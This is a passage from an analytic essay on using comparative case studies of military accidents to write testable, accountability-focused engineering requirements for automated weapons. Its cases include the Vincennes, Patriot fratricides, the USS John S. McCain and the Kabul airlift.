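# Using case studies of military accidents to set engineering requirements for accountable weapons

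## What the method is and what it should produce

Multi-case analysis of military accidents is a way to find out what weapon builders should do differently. A reviewer takes several accidents that involved automated weapons or mistaken targeting, asks the same questions about each, and draws conclusions from the comparison. The work usually starts with reports of accidents such as a missile battery shooting down a friendly jet, a warship destroying an airliner, or a bomber hitting an embassy. The reviewer must turn these into requirements for the builders of the next weapon that are specific enough for a tester to check. The requirements should keep the weapon accountable, so that after a wrong engagement identifiable people can explain it and bear the consequences.

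One accident shows why a single report is seldom enough. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and a professor of robotics, retells the case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Someone on an airborne radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters into the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters never learned of it, and the fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. One government investigation counted 130 causal human errors. Most of these must be contributing factors, meaning conditions or decisions that made the accident more likely or worse but were not necessarily sufficient to cause it. No builder can design against all 130, and a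 reviewer has to compare several accidents to tell which factors were specific to that morning and which would recur with another crew and other equipment.

Two technical terms recur in this literature. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is equipment that queries an aircraft electronically and treats a valid reply as a sign that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a valid reply does not show that the aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or a wrong code may also fail to give one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Suppose a screen labels a radar track as an incoming missile, and the operator fires because of the label even though the track is climbing like an airliner. This is automation bias if the operator could see the climb. If the display hid it, the operator had no contrary evidence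 to neglect, and the reviewer should examine the display.

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The names of the weapon types usually come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that no definition of a fully autonomous weapon system is universally accepted and that the Directive's is cited most often. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also notes that international forums have no agreed definition.

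Under the Directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy fits this definition. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its seeker detects a radar transmitter and then dives on it. A crew decides where to send the Harpy and what kind of emitter it should look for, but nobody picks out the particular radar. Choosing "enemy radars" does not count as selecting a target, because a general class of targets is not a "specific target group" under the Directive.

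An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system, fits this definition in its automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track, identify and rank potential targets, provided the operator decides which ones to engage. The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile with its own radar, is semi-autonomous because it homes in on an aircraft the pilot has selected.

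The Department of Defense names no fielded systems in the Directive, so these placements come from applying its wording and are open to argument. A Patriot crew can also run the system so that each launch needs an operator's approval, which makes it semi-autonomous for that engagement. The reviewer therefore has to record the mode at the moment of firing. The Directive classes "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on, so the classification depends partly on what crews do. In a crowded sky, the same missile can hit an aircraft that nobody selected.

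Authors also define these terms differently. For Cummings, an automated system applies clear rules to unambiguous data, while an autonomous one has to interpret an unstructured world and decide under uncertainty. She therefore classifies the Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome as primarily automated and the Tomahawk cruise missile as a hybrid. Under the Directive, a Tomahawk that an operator has sent against a chosen building is clearly semi-autonomous. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, stays closer to the Directive and sorts systems by whether the human is in the loop (the machine waits for approval), on the loop (the human can halt it) or out of the loop (the human cannot intervene in time). A reviewer who combines classifications from several such studies in one table first has to convert them to a common set of definitions.

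The Directive's terms suit this work because they distinguish types of weapon about which an inquiry can fairly ask different questions. For a semi-autonomous weapon, it can ask the operator why he selected the target. For an operator-supervised weapon, it can ask why nobody stopped the engagement and whether anyone had time to. If no one could intervene, it has to examine the decision to activate the weapon in that place, with those settings.

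The definitions above come from the January 2023 version of the Directive and may be out of date. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which puts the deadline at about 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. A reviewer who cites the definitions should give their date and check the department's directives site for a later version.

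Revising the definition could also change which events count as weapon accidents. CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and times strikes should itself count as a weapon system. If the department accepted that, a strike that began with a bad entry in a targeting program would be a weapon accident even if the bomb worked perfectly. Reviewers already have good reason to include such strikes, whatever the definition, because the people who built the targeting process also made design decisions.

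### Accountability and its neighbours

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear consequences for it. People often use the word for three other things, and a review that confuses any of them with accountability will produce requirements for the wrong thing.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which depends on what that person knew and could have done. An operator with ten seconds and a misleading screen may deserve very little blame, but he still owes the inquiry an account of what he saw. Legal liability concerns whether a court can impose punishment or damages. Cummings wrote in 2019 that the United States indemnifies weapon manufacturers against accidents on the battlefield, a policy she wants banned. Even with this indemnity, a contract could oblige a manufacturer's engineers to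 explain a design choice to investigators. The engineers would then be partly accountable, since they would have to answer but face few consequences.

Safety depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Scharre considers safety alone, expressly setting aside legal and moral responsibility and accountability. In his analysis, the damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task and surroundings are, and on how much time passes before an operator can correct it. A failing car can do more damage than a failing toaster, for example, because it operates among pedestrians. This assessment of damage does not depend on whether anyone could explain the failure afterwards.

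A weapon can be safe even if no one can be held accountable for what it does. For example, a ship's defensive gun might serve for ten years without ever firing at anything it should not. The contractor might have set some of its thresholds, the programme office changed others, and successive crews adjusted the rest, with no record in the system of who did what. If the gun then hit a fishing boat, no one could say whose decision had made the boat meet the firing criteria.

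The reverse happened in Belgrade in May 1999, when a US aircraft dropped a GPS-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the coordinates, based partly on faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the error. Cummings holds that the line of accountability was still "quite clear", because people had chosen and approved the target in advance. Her point covers the first half of the definition, that someone could be asked. It does not show that anyone bore consequences, so a reviewer should record the two separately.

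Military doctrine makes a related distinction. Hepworth and colleagues quote the Australian Defence Force's account of command, which lists responsibility, authority and accountability as three separate things that a commander has. The separation matters to engineers because a commander may be formally accountable for an air-defence battery yet lack the authority to change its settings, or the records to explain what it did. The duty to answer for a weapon comes from law and the chain of command, but engineers can supply the records and controls that a commander needs to fulfil it.

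### Requirements and recommendations

An engineering requirement is a statement of what a system or its developer must do, written so that compliance can be checked. The difference from a recommendation is easiest to see on a single subject, such as whether operators know what mode their weapon is in. A recommendation might read:

> Operators should have a clearer picture of the weapon's current mode.

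A requirement on the same subject might read:

> Whenever the weapon can fire without further operator input, every operator's display shall show this continuously. The display shall show any change of mode within one second. The system shall record the time of each change and who ordered it.

A tester can determine whether a design passes by switching the mode a hundred times, timing the display, and comparing the log with a list of who was at the controls. The one-second limit is only an illustration; a real limit would have to be based on evidence of how quickly engagements unfold. The first two sentences of the requirement mainly serve safety, and the last serves accountability.

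A requirement can be binding without being checkable. In the Directive, the Department of Defense requires developers to build interfaces that "provide transparent feedback on system status", but two competent testers could look at the same screen and disagree about whether it complies. The department evidently recognizes this problem, because in the same document it makes senior officials responsible for formulating "concrete, testable requirements", both for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI and for putting the department's ethical principles for AI into practice. Multi-case analysis can help produce such requirements, since each accident provides a specific example of how a vaguely worded duty went unmet.

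Non-binding advice can fail to reach a weapon's specification. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for the US Congress, published a review based on a survey of ten officials who were building ten AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. But according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are in a memo and are "not a department instruction". The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage,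 so it cannot measure the Pentagon as a whole, but it does show that a project's staff can know a sound principle without the project's requirements including it.

### The steps, and where they come from

The method has six steps. Reviewers first choose the accidents, using criteria that do not depend on the conclusion they hope to reach. They then reconstruct each accident from its records, establishing what the people and equipment did, in what order, and what each person could have known at the time. Next, they trace the causes back from the last human action to the design, testing and training decisions that shaped it. They compare the cases to see which contributing factors recur and under what conditions. They then use those findings to write requirements, each with a way to check it. Finally, they test the requirements on accidents they did not use in writing them, asking whether compliance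 would have changed the outcome or at least left someone able to explain it.

This sequence is drawn from practice and is not a published standard. Researchers have used parts of it for different purposes. Scharre uses the theory of accidents in complex systems to ask how the risks of autonomous weapons differ from those of semi-autonomous ones. John Hawley, of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in 2017 about the demands that the Patriot's automation placed on its crews. Cummings uses the Black Hawk shootdown and the embassy bombing to argue that certifying weapons matters more than insisting on human control at the moment of firing. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study compares military accidents to trace them to how armed forces acquire and develop software. Of these, Cummings's article is the easiest to check against the six steps, and it skips several. She presents her two cases as vignettes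 to frame a debate, gives no rule for choosing them, and moves from them to policy without testing the result on a third. That is reasonable in an opinion article but would be weak support for a specification.

### Why the accidents are mostly old

The requirements are for future weapons, but nearly all of this material concerns weapons that used older automation, or none, to choose targets. This is because few accidents with autonomous weapons have been publicly investigated. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", and in 2019 Cummings knew of no offensive ones in use on dynamic battlefields. Those statements may no longer hold in 2026, but a weapon can enter service long before an inquiry into one of its failures becomes public. Reviewers need that inquiry because they can't trace a failure to a design decision without a record of what the operator saw and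 what the machine was set to do.

Older accidents are still good evidence. In the Directive, the Department of Defense lists causes of failure in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including human error, faulty interaction between human and machine, degraded communications, coding errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, and none of these is new. The controller who never heard about the Black Hawks would be just as dangerous if a weapon depended on his information.

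Old accidents provide no experience of machines that learned to recognise targets from data. Cummings describes a test in which an image-recognition program identified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but failed when they were in unusual ones, such as a bus on its side. She notes that engineers could not predict when such errors would occur. Vision systems have improved since 2019, so her example is weak evidence of how often a current one would fail, but a reviewer still won't find a failure of this kind in any 1994 accident report. Requirements for a learned recogniser's behaviour therefore need evidence from tests and experiments, though the old reports can still inform requirements for the people, displays and records around it.

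## Choosing the accidents

The choice of accidents can determine a review's conclusions. A reviewer who picks four shootdowns in which a crew misread a display will almost certainly conclude that displays are the problem. To guard against this, the reviewer has to decide what group of systems the accidents represent, how many to study, whether they should resemble one another, and whether to include operations that went well. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives reasons for most of these decisions, so readers can check each one.

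Ding, a political scientist, asks how software contributes to military accidents. He studies the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988; the Patriot batteries involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003; and the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017. For contrast, he also studies the software that planned flights for the 2021 Kabul airlift, an operation that went well.

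### The explanations to tell apart

A reviewer can't know which accidents will be useful without knowing which explanations they are meant to separate. Ding has three.

Charles Perrow proposed normal accidents theory in 1984, after the reactor failure at Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. These systems are complex, meaning that nobody can fully foresee how their parts will interact, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. Tight coupling requires central control, but complexity requires people on the spot to make decisions, and no organization can fully provide both.

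Other researchers replied by studying aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids that had avoided disaster, which they called high reliability organizations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists five traits they found. Such organizations study their near misses, consider several interpretations of an event, have a few people watching the whole system at all times, practise improvising, and let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations. On this view, accidents happen where these habits are missing.

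Ding calls his own explanation software development lifecycle theory. It starts years earlier, with how an armed force buys software. Under the "waterfall" model, developers specify the requirements, then design, build, test and deploy the system in that order, and the people who will operate it have little say until near the end. He traces three problems to this: interfaces confuse their users, developers miss hazards because they don't know how crews will use the system, and crews report other hazards when they are too late or too costly to fix.

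The three theories lead a reviewer to expect different things in the records:

| | Normal accidents | High reliability organizations | Software development lifecycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose decisions matter most | The military organization that runs the system | The military organization that runs the system | Contractors and senior procurement officials |
| When they make them | During design and in operation | After the system enters service, especially in training | At the contract and specification stage, often a decade or more before |
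| How software contributes | It adds complexity and tight coupling | Crews lack the training to manage it | Developers did not build in users' feedback |
| What sets off the accident | A new and unexpected interaction between parts | A mistake that grows because operators fail to maintain safety | A predictable problem that nobody fixed |

Most accidents offer some evidence for all three explanations, so Ding looks first for evidence that fits only his own. Such evidence would be a hazard that people knew about before the accident, that came from how the software was developed, and that neither made the system more complex nor could have been removed by training. His example is a Patriot battery at Dhahran that failed to stop a Scud missile during the 1991 Gulf War, killing 28 US soldiers. The Patriot's computer tracked targets less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had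 written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without a reboot.

His second test is much easier to pass. He asks whether the development process made the system complex or left the crew unable to manage it. If so, evidence for a rival theory also counts as evidence for his. Developers create most of the complexity in any software system, so it is hard to see how the theory could fail this test. A reviewer using this test should first write down what would count against the theory, such as an operator misreading a display that operators helped design.

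### What the accidents stand for

The population is the set of systems that the conclusions are meant to cover. Ding's population is military software for navigation, planning and weapon control, in settings where safety competes with combat effectiveness. He warns that lessons from civilian systems where safety comes first, such as air traffic control, may not apply. His population includes more than weapons, and the McCain case shows what a reviewer gains and loses from that breadth.

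At 05:24 on 21 August 2017, the McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when it turned into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's touch-screen steering system to a backup mode, in which one station could take over steering from another without anyone intending it. The crew came to believe they had lost steering, and the ship swung to port while they tried to regain it.

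Ding blames the development of the steering system. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists when it modernized the controls. Sailors told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. Partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions, the captain had grown used to the backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards.

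The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, weighed the causes differently. *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It lists the backup mode only as a contributing factor. A high reliability theorist would have reached a conclusion close to this. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, and Ding quotes that finding. He mentions the poor training too, but not that the NTSB ranked it above the design. A reviewer who takes a case from someone else's study should check the official finding, because the study's author had a theory to defend.

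The McCain case can support a requirement that every operator can always see which station is in control, since weapons also have modes and more than one console, but it can't support any requirement about identifying targets. The case is also useful for studying accountability. The captain pleaded guilty to negligence in 2018, according to Professional Mariner, and the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but Ding reports that nobody responsible for developing the software was held accountable.

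### How many to take

One accident is too few because decision-makers tend to over-learn from it. Comparing several accidents is a version of what the political scientists George and Bennett call structured, focused comparison, in which researchers ask the same questions of each case and cover only certain aspects of it. One purpose of that method was to discourage policymakers from relying on a single historical analogy.

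King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Determining What to Observe*, object that the method can't identify causes when there are more possible causes than cases. They imagine a researcher with three case studies of countries building a weapon together and seven plausible reasons why such projects succeed. However rich the descriptions, almost any combination of the seven reasons will fit three cases. A smaller version makes the arithmetic visible. Let an outcome Y depend on two factors, X₁ and X₂, whose effects b₁ and b₂ are unknown, and suppose the only case has X₁ = 3, X₂ = 5 and Y = 35. Then

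35 = 3b₁ + 5b₂

This equation holds for b₁ = 10 and b₂ = 1, for b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 4, and for b₁ = −10 and b₂ = 13. In the last solution X₁ reduces the outcome, so the single case can't even show whether X₁ causes the outcome or helps prevent it.

In all three of Ding's accidents, the system was complex, the crew lacked training or experience, and the developers had heard too little from users. Ten more accidents with the same three features wouldn't help a reviewer tell which of them contributed. The reviewer needs cases with some of these features but not others, such as a complex weapon that its crews helped to design.

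To learn more from a few cases, King and colleagues suggest considering fewer possible causes and breaking each case into smaller observations. For example, the development history of one weapon might contain forty fault reports, and the reviewer can check whether the developer fixed each fault. King and colleagues also suggest following a few detailed studies with a shallower look at many more cases, checking only the factors that the detailed studies identified.

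The reviewer must also decide what counts as one case. Ding treats the three Patriot incidents as one because the batteries shared a development history. That is right for a claim about how armies develop or buy software, since three failures of the same software are not independent evidence. For a claim about crew training, a reviewer could count them separately if the crews were different. Counted this way, three to five cases is a reasonable number for a review that has to reconstruct each one in detail. The limit is how much work the reviewers can do, since no statistical rule sets the number.

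### Alike or different

Comparing cases that are alike in most respects makes it easier to see the effect of the remaining difference. If a factor appears in very different cases, it isn't peculiar to one ship or company. Robert Yin, whose textbook *Case Study Research* is a standard guide, compares a set of cases to a series of experiments. The researcher picks some cases because the explanation predicts the same result again, and others because it predicts a different result for a stated reason.

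Ding deliberately chose three dissimilar accidents. They span almost thirty years and involve the Army and the Navy, missiles and steering, and three main contractors. If late feedback from users mattered in all of them, it is hard to blame one firm's bad habits.

Ding also picked accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the rival theories. Scharre, for example, presents the Patriot fratricides as normal accidents. Levy's *Case Studies* includes such "least likely" cases among the standard designs, because a theory gains more support from succeeding where it seemed likely to fail. But the Patriot and McCain cases were easier tests of Ding's theory than their reputation suggests, because he had good reason to expect development flaws in both before he began. In 2017 Hawley had traced the Patriot's troubles to its development, and by 2019 the NTSB had criticized the McCain's touch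 screens.

All of his cases are American. Ding says that ideally he would have included others, but he chose cases based on his access to interviewees and archives. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, notes that scholars quite commonly admit to choosing cases for practical reasons. Such choices can still distort the result, as King and colleagues show with a researcher who studies opposition to communist rule in Czechoslovakia and Poland because she reads Czech and Polish. Her languages have nothing to do with her theory, but choosing cases by language leads her to omit Hungary, where no large national movement arose. In Ding's study, the US Department of Defense bought every system, so the accidents differ very little in the one thing his theory is about. King and colleagues recommend reading enough about the omitted cases to judge the direction of the bias. For a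 review of weapons, that could mean reading the public record of one or two foreign shootdowns to see how the developers had worked with the crews.

Choosing cases at random would not solve this. King and colleagues imagine a researcher who can study only two of three cases, whose outcomes are high, medium and low. Two of the three pairs leave out one end of the scale, so a random draw gives a biased picture two times out of three. With only a handful of accidents, it is better to choose deliberately and publish the selection rule. The rule matters because Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found in simulations that selection rules differ strongly in how reliably they lead to valid conclusions about causes.

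### Operations that went well

A reviewer who studies only accidents can find out what they have in common, but not whether successful operations have it too. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, calls this selecting on the dependent variable, and her main example is economic growth. Many scholars who had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while their governments repressed labour, concluded that the repression contributed to growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, and repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, with a slightly negative slope.

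Ding addresses this problem with the case of the Kabul airlift. In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Afghanistan. Planners used SlapShot, a tool from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in short cycles with its users. When the surge in flights overloaded the tool, the developers repaired it the same day with help from liaison officers in the operations centre. Ding reasons that the operation was complex and too rushed for the steady learning of a high reliability organization, so neither rival theory fully explains why the software performed so well.

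The comparison between the Patriot and SlapShot is weaker than it looks. SlapShot did not have to tell friend from enemy. A Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire, whereas the Kabul airlift could continue through a long software failure. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the Kessel Run* (2022), Colonel Brian Beachkofski, Kessel Run's commander, writes that SlapShot crashed completely during a repair that took just over twelve hours. A system that can fail for much of a day without causing an accident isn't tightly coupled, so normal accidents theory gives no reason to expect a disaster in Kabul, and the good outcome is not evidence against the theory.

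The software also had the kind of flaw that Ding blames on the waterfall model. Beachkofski says his team already knew the tool could not handle a large surge and had put off the fix until the following summer. The delayed fix closely resembles the unused patch at Dhahran. Kessel Run's closeness to its users sped up the repair but did not prevent the failure. Accounts also differ on how long the failure lasted. Coleman's *Kessel Run's SlapShot saves lives*, written for the unit's public affairs office, calls the outage "brief" and dates it a day earlier.

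Other people may deserve more of the credit for safety. *How airmen used a single Google Doc to save thousands of lives* (Roza, 2023) describes how a few airmen at Kabul's single runway assigned landing times in an online spreadsheet. They had no radar, and several aircraft got automatic collision warnings. The warnings stopped after the airmen began using a Humvee's more powerful radio to talk to aircraft up to 50 miles away and marking the aircraft's positions on a sheet of paper taped to the vehicle. High reliability theorists would look for just this kind of improvisation by people on the spot. Ding also quotes the general in charge as calling Kessel Run's software "a reliable, adaptable tool", but the full quotation, in Blumenstein's *Kessel Run's C2IMERA used during Afghan evacuation*, shows that the general was talking about a different application, which gathers reports from air bases.

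Ding concedes that the airlift was a single mission and that a mishap would have had different consequences from those in his other cases. The airlift is fair evidence that developers who work closely with users can repair planning software quickly, but it does not adequately test whether this makes weapon control safer.

A better comparison would keep the weapon and the decision the same. Ding counts the three Patriot incidents among 12 engagements in the war, so a reviewer could ask what was different about the other nine. But all 12 involved the same software, so the comparison could show the effect of crews, settings and surroundings but not of development. To test the effect of development, the reviewer needs a weapon whose crews tried out early versions. The programme that Kessel Run replaced had the same task and users, but it had delivered no working code after ten years, so it could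 not have caused an accident.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the accident-free systems matter. Suppose a reviewer studies four weapon systems that had serious accidents and finds that in all four, operators first tried the software after the developers had frozen the design. The reviewer then checks 16 similar systems that had no accident. The likelihood ratio is the share of accident systems with this feature divided by the share of accident-free systems with it.

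- If 14 of the 16 accident-free systems have the feature, the ratio is (4/4) ÷ (14/16) = 1.14.
- If only 4 of the 16 have it, the ratio is (4/4) ÷ (4/16) = 4.

Knowing that a system has the feature multiplies the odds that it had an accident by this ratio. Of the 20 systems, 4 had accidents, or 20%. With a ratio of 1.14, the share among systems with the feature is 4 in 18, or 22%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from knowing about the feature. With a ratio of 4, the share is 4 in 8, or 50%. Chance also explains the lower ratio much better than the higher one. If accidents had struck four of the 20 systems at random, all four would have had the feature about 63% of the time when 18 systems have it, but only about 1.4% of the time when eight do, even though the accident reports would read the same in both cases.

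The real ratio for waterfall development seems to be near the lower figure. Ding writes that military software development typically follows that model, and if so, most accident-free systems were developed that way too. A narrower feature, such as a hazard that crews reported and the developer did not address, might better distinguish systems that had accidents from those that did not. But accident-free systems may also have many neglected reports, so researchers would need to check their records.

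The search has to be equally thorough for systems with and without accidents. Investigators may spend months on the history of a weapon that killed someone, but hardly anyone studies a weapon that never did. If a quick look at the 16 accident-free systems found the feature in four of them when 14 really had it, the ratio would rise from 1.14 to 4 only because the search was careless. Checking the same few documents for all 20 systems is safer. The systems should also have had similar use, since a missile battery that stays in storage will have no accidents on record.

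### What a few cases can establish

Researchers who do case studies reply to all this with process tracing, which means testing an explanation of one case by checking whether each step it predicts left evidence. Bennett and Elman (2006), in *Qualitative Research*, treat it as a key method for work within a single case, and Understanding Society's *George and Bennett on case study methodology* (2014) presents the argument that researchers can learn what caused an event by studying it in detail. If an unnoticed transfer of steering helped to cause the McCain collision, the ship's records should show control moving between stations before the turn, and the crew should have acted as if the steering had failed. A reviewer can check both without knowing anything about other ships. If the evidence supports each step, the finding is valid even if every other destroyer in the fleet has the same screens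 and has never had a collision.

Studying only accidents can show a reviewer what happened in each one, but it can still mislead them. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) argues that qualitative researchers should worry about selection bias even if they don't care whether their findings generalize. In an accident report, a tired crew and a cluttered screen may seem to have contributed to the accident, but the reviewer can't tell from the report whether both were also present every night when nothing went wrong.

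A few well-traced cases can show that a path to failure exists and can refute some general claims. For example, one accident involving a weapon that its crews had helped to design would show that late feedback is not necessary for an accident, and one accident-free weapon with late feedback would show that it is not sufficient. But a few cases can't show how often the path leads to an accident, or how many accidents a requirement would prevent.

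For many requirements, it is enough to show that a design flaw can lead to an accident. Showing every operator which station has control is cheap, so one collision is a good reason to do it. Changing how an entire defence department buys software is expensive, and a reviewer who proposes that based on four cases needs to know how common the problem is among systems that never failed. Finding out takes an accident database and a count of the systems in use.

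## Reconstructing an accident from its records

After choosing an accident, reviewers build a case file, a dated list of events with a source for each. For a weapon accident, the file must separate what the machine showed, what people said and what was true. The USS Vincennes case is a good one to practice on because the ship's computers tracked the airliner almost second by second, and the crew's memories often contradict the recordings.

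The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people aboard. The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry and finished it in 25 days.

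### Ranking the sources

Some sources are closer to the event than others, and some are easier for people to change afterwards. For physical facts such as altitude, a reasonable order is:

1. System recordings. A courier took the Vincennes's data tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia within three days. Analysts there recovered the airliner's altitude, speed and IFF replies, along with many of the buttons that operators had pressed.
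2. Findings of fact in official inquiries. Investigators can compare tapes, logs and witnesses that outsiders never see. Their opinions rank lower, because they are arguments from the facts.
3. Audits. Government auditors had examined the testing of Aegis before the shootdown, so the outcome could not have coloured their interviews. But audits of this kind seldom contain anything about the accident itself.
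4. Testimony given soon afterwards. Fogarty held his hearings 10 to 16 days after the shootdown. Witnesses are useful on what they believed and poor on numbers. One operator remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, but the tapes put it at 8,400.
5. Later interviews. These can uncover design decisions that no inquiry asked about. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on Aegis in the 1970s, recalls a fierce argument with his boss about its displays. He took a side in that argument, so a reviewer should look for documents that support his account.
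6. Secondary accounts, such as news stories and academic articles. These are mainly good for finding better sources.

The order depends on the question. A radar tape can't show what Rogers believed, so his testimony comes first for that.

Recordings also have gaps. Analysts could not extract data from the part of Aegis that served Rogers and his senior officers, so nobody knows what they called up on their consoles. The ship recorded many voice circuits, but Fogarty's list of them omits the internal ones that operators used to tell Rogers about the aircraft. The evidence that someone reported the airliner as descending, the most disputed statement of the day, therefore comes from people's memories.

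### The timeline

The reviewer has to put every source on the same clock before arranging events in order. Fogarty uses Greenwich Mean Time and puts the airliner's takeoff at 06:47, which he converts to 10:17 local time. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* gives 9:47 a.m. These are probably the same moment, since Iranian time was three and a half hours ahead of Greenwich and the newspaper's figure fits a zone three hours ahead. The flight was scheduled to leave at 9:50 Iranian time, so a reviewer who compared this with the newspaper's 9:47 would think it had left three minutes early. It left 27 minutes late, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed the delay among the circumstances that made the aircraft look suspicious.

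The reviewer also needs to know where each piece of information appeared. To see an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select its track and read a number on a small screen at the console. The four large screens that the senior officers watched showed position, course and speed, but could not show live altitude.

In the table below, the Aegis data come from the tapes, and the crew's statements come from radio recordings and testimony. Distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

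| Time (GMT) | Aegis data | What the crew said or did | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track, number 4474, over the Bandar Abbas runway at 47 miles and 900 feet; IFF Mode III, code 6760 | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for every track from Iran | Flight 655 had taken off, sending the code its control tower had assigned |
| 06:48 | Track number changed to 4131, the number that another US ship, USS Sides, was using | The tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the senior officers, later recalled the change | It was the same aircraft |
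| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; still only Mode III | The identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply and a possible F-14 | The airliner was not sending Mode II, a military signal |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Rogers's air-warfare adviser told the task force commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him | The airliner was inside its assigned airway |
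| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire while operators repeated warnings by radio | The pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, then 14 miles, 12,000 feet | According to Fogarty, the altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until about 15 miles, and then the coordinator reported a descent | The airliner was still climbing |
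| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turned the firing key | The airliner was still climbing |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The ship later reported that it had shot down an F-14 | The first missile hit Flight 655 |

The F-14 label probably began with a real signal from the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor used a separate IFF unit that received signals from one area at a time and did not automatically follow a selected track. He left it pointed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded the unit could have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The coordinator then queried the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply, which both civil and military aircraft can send. The crew still kept the label.

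### Why the crew reported a descent

The reviewer can test each explanation of the false report by asking what it should have left in the records.

Fogarty's main explanation is scenario fulfilment, in which people who expect something to happen unconsciously distort information that doesn't fit. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed, advised him on this. They thought the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking and distorted the data to match. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the Fourth of July, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already in a gunfight.

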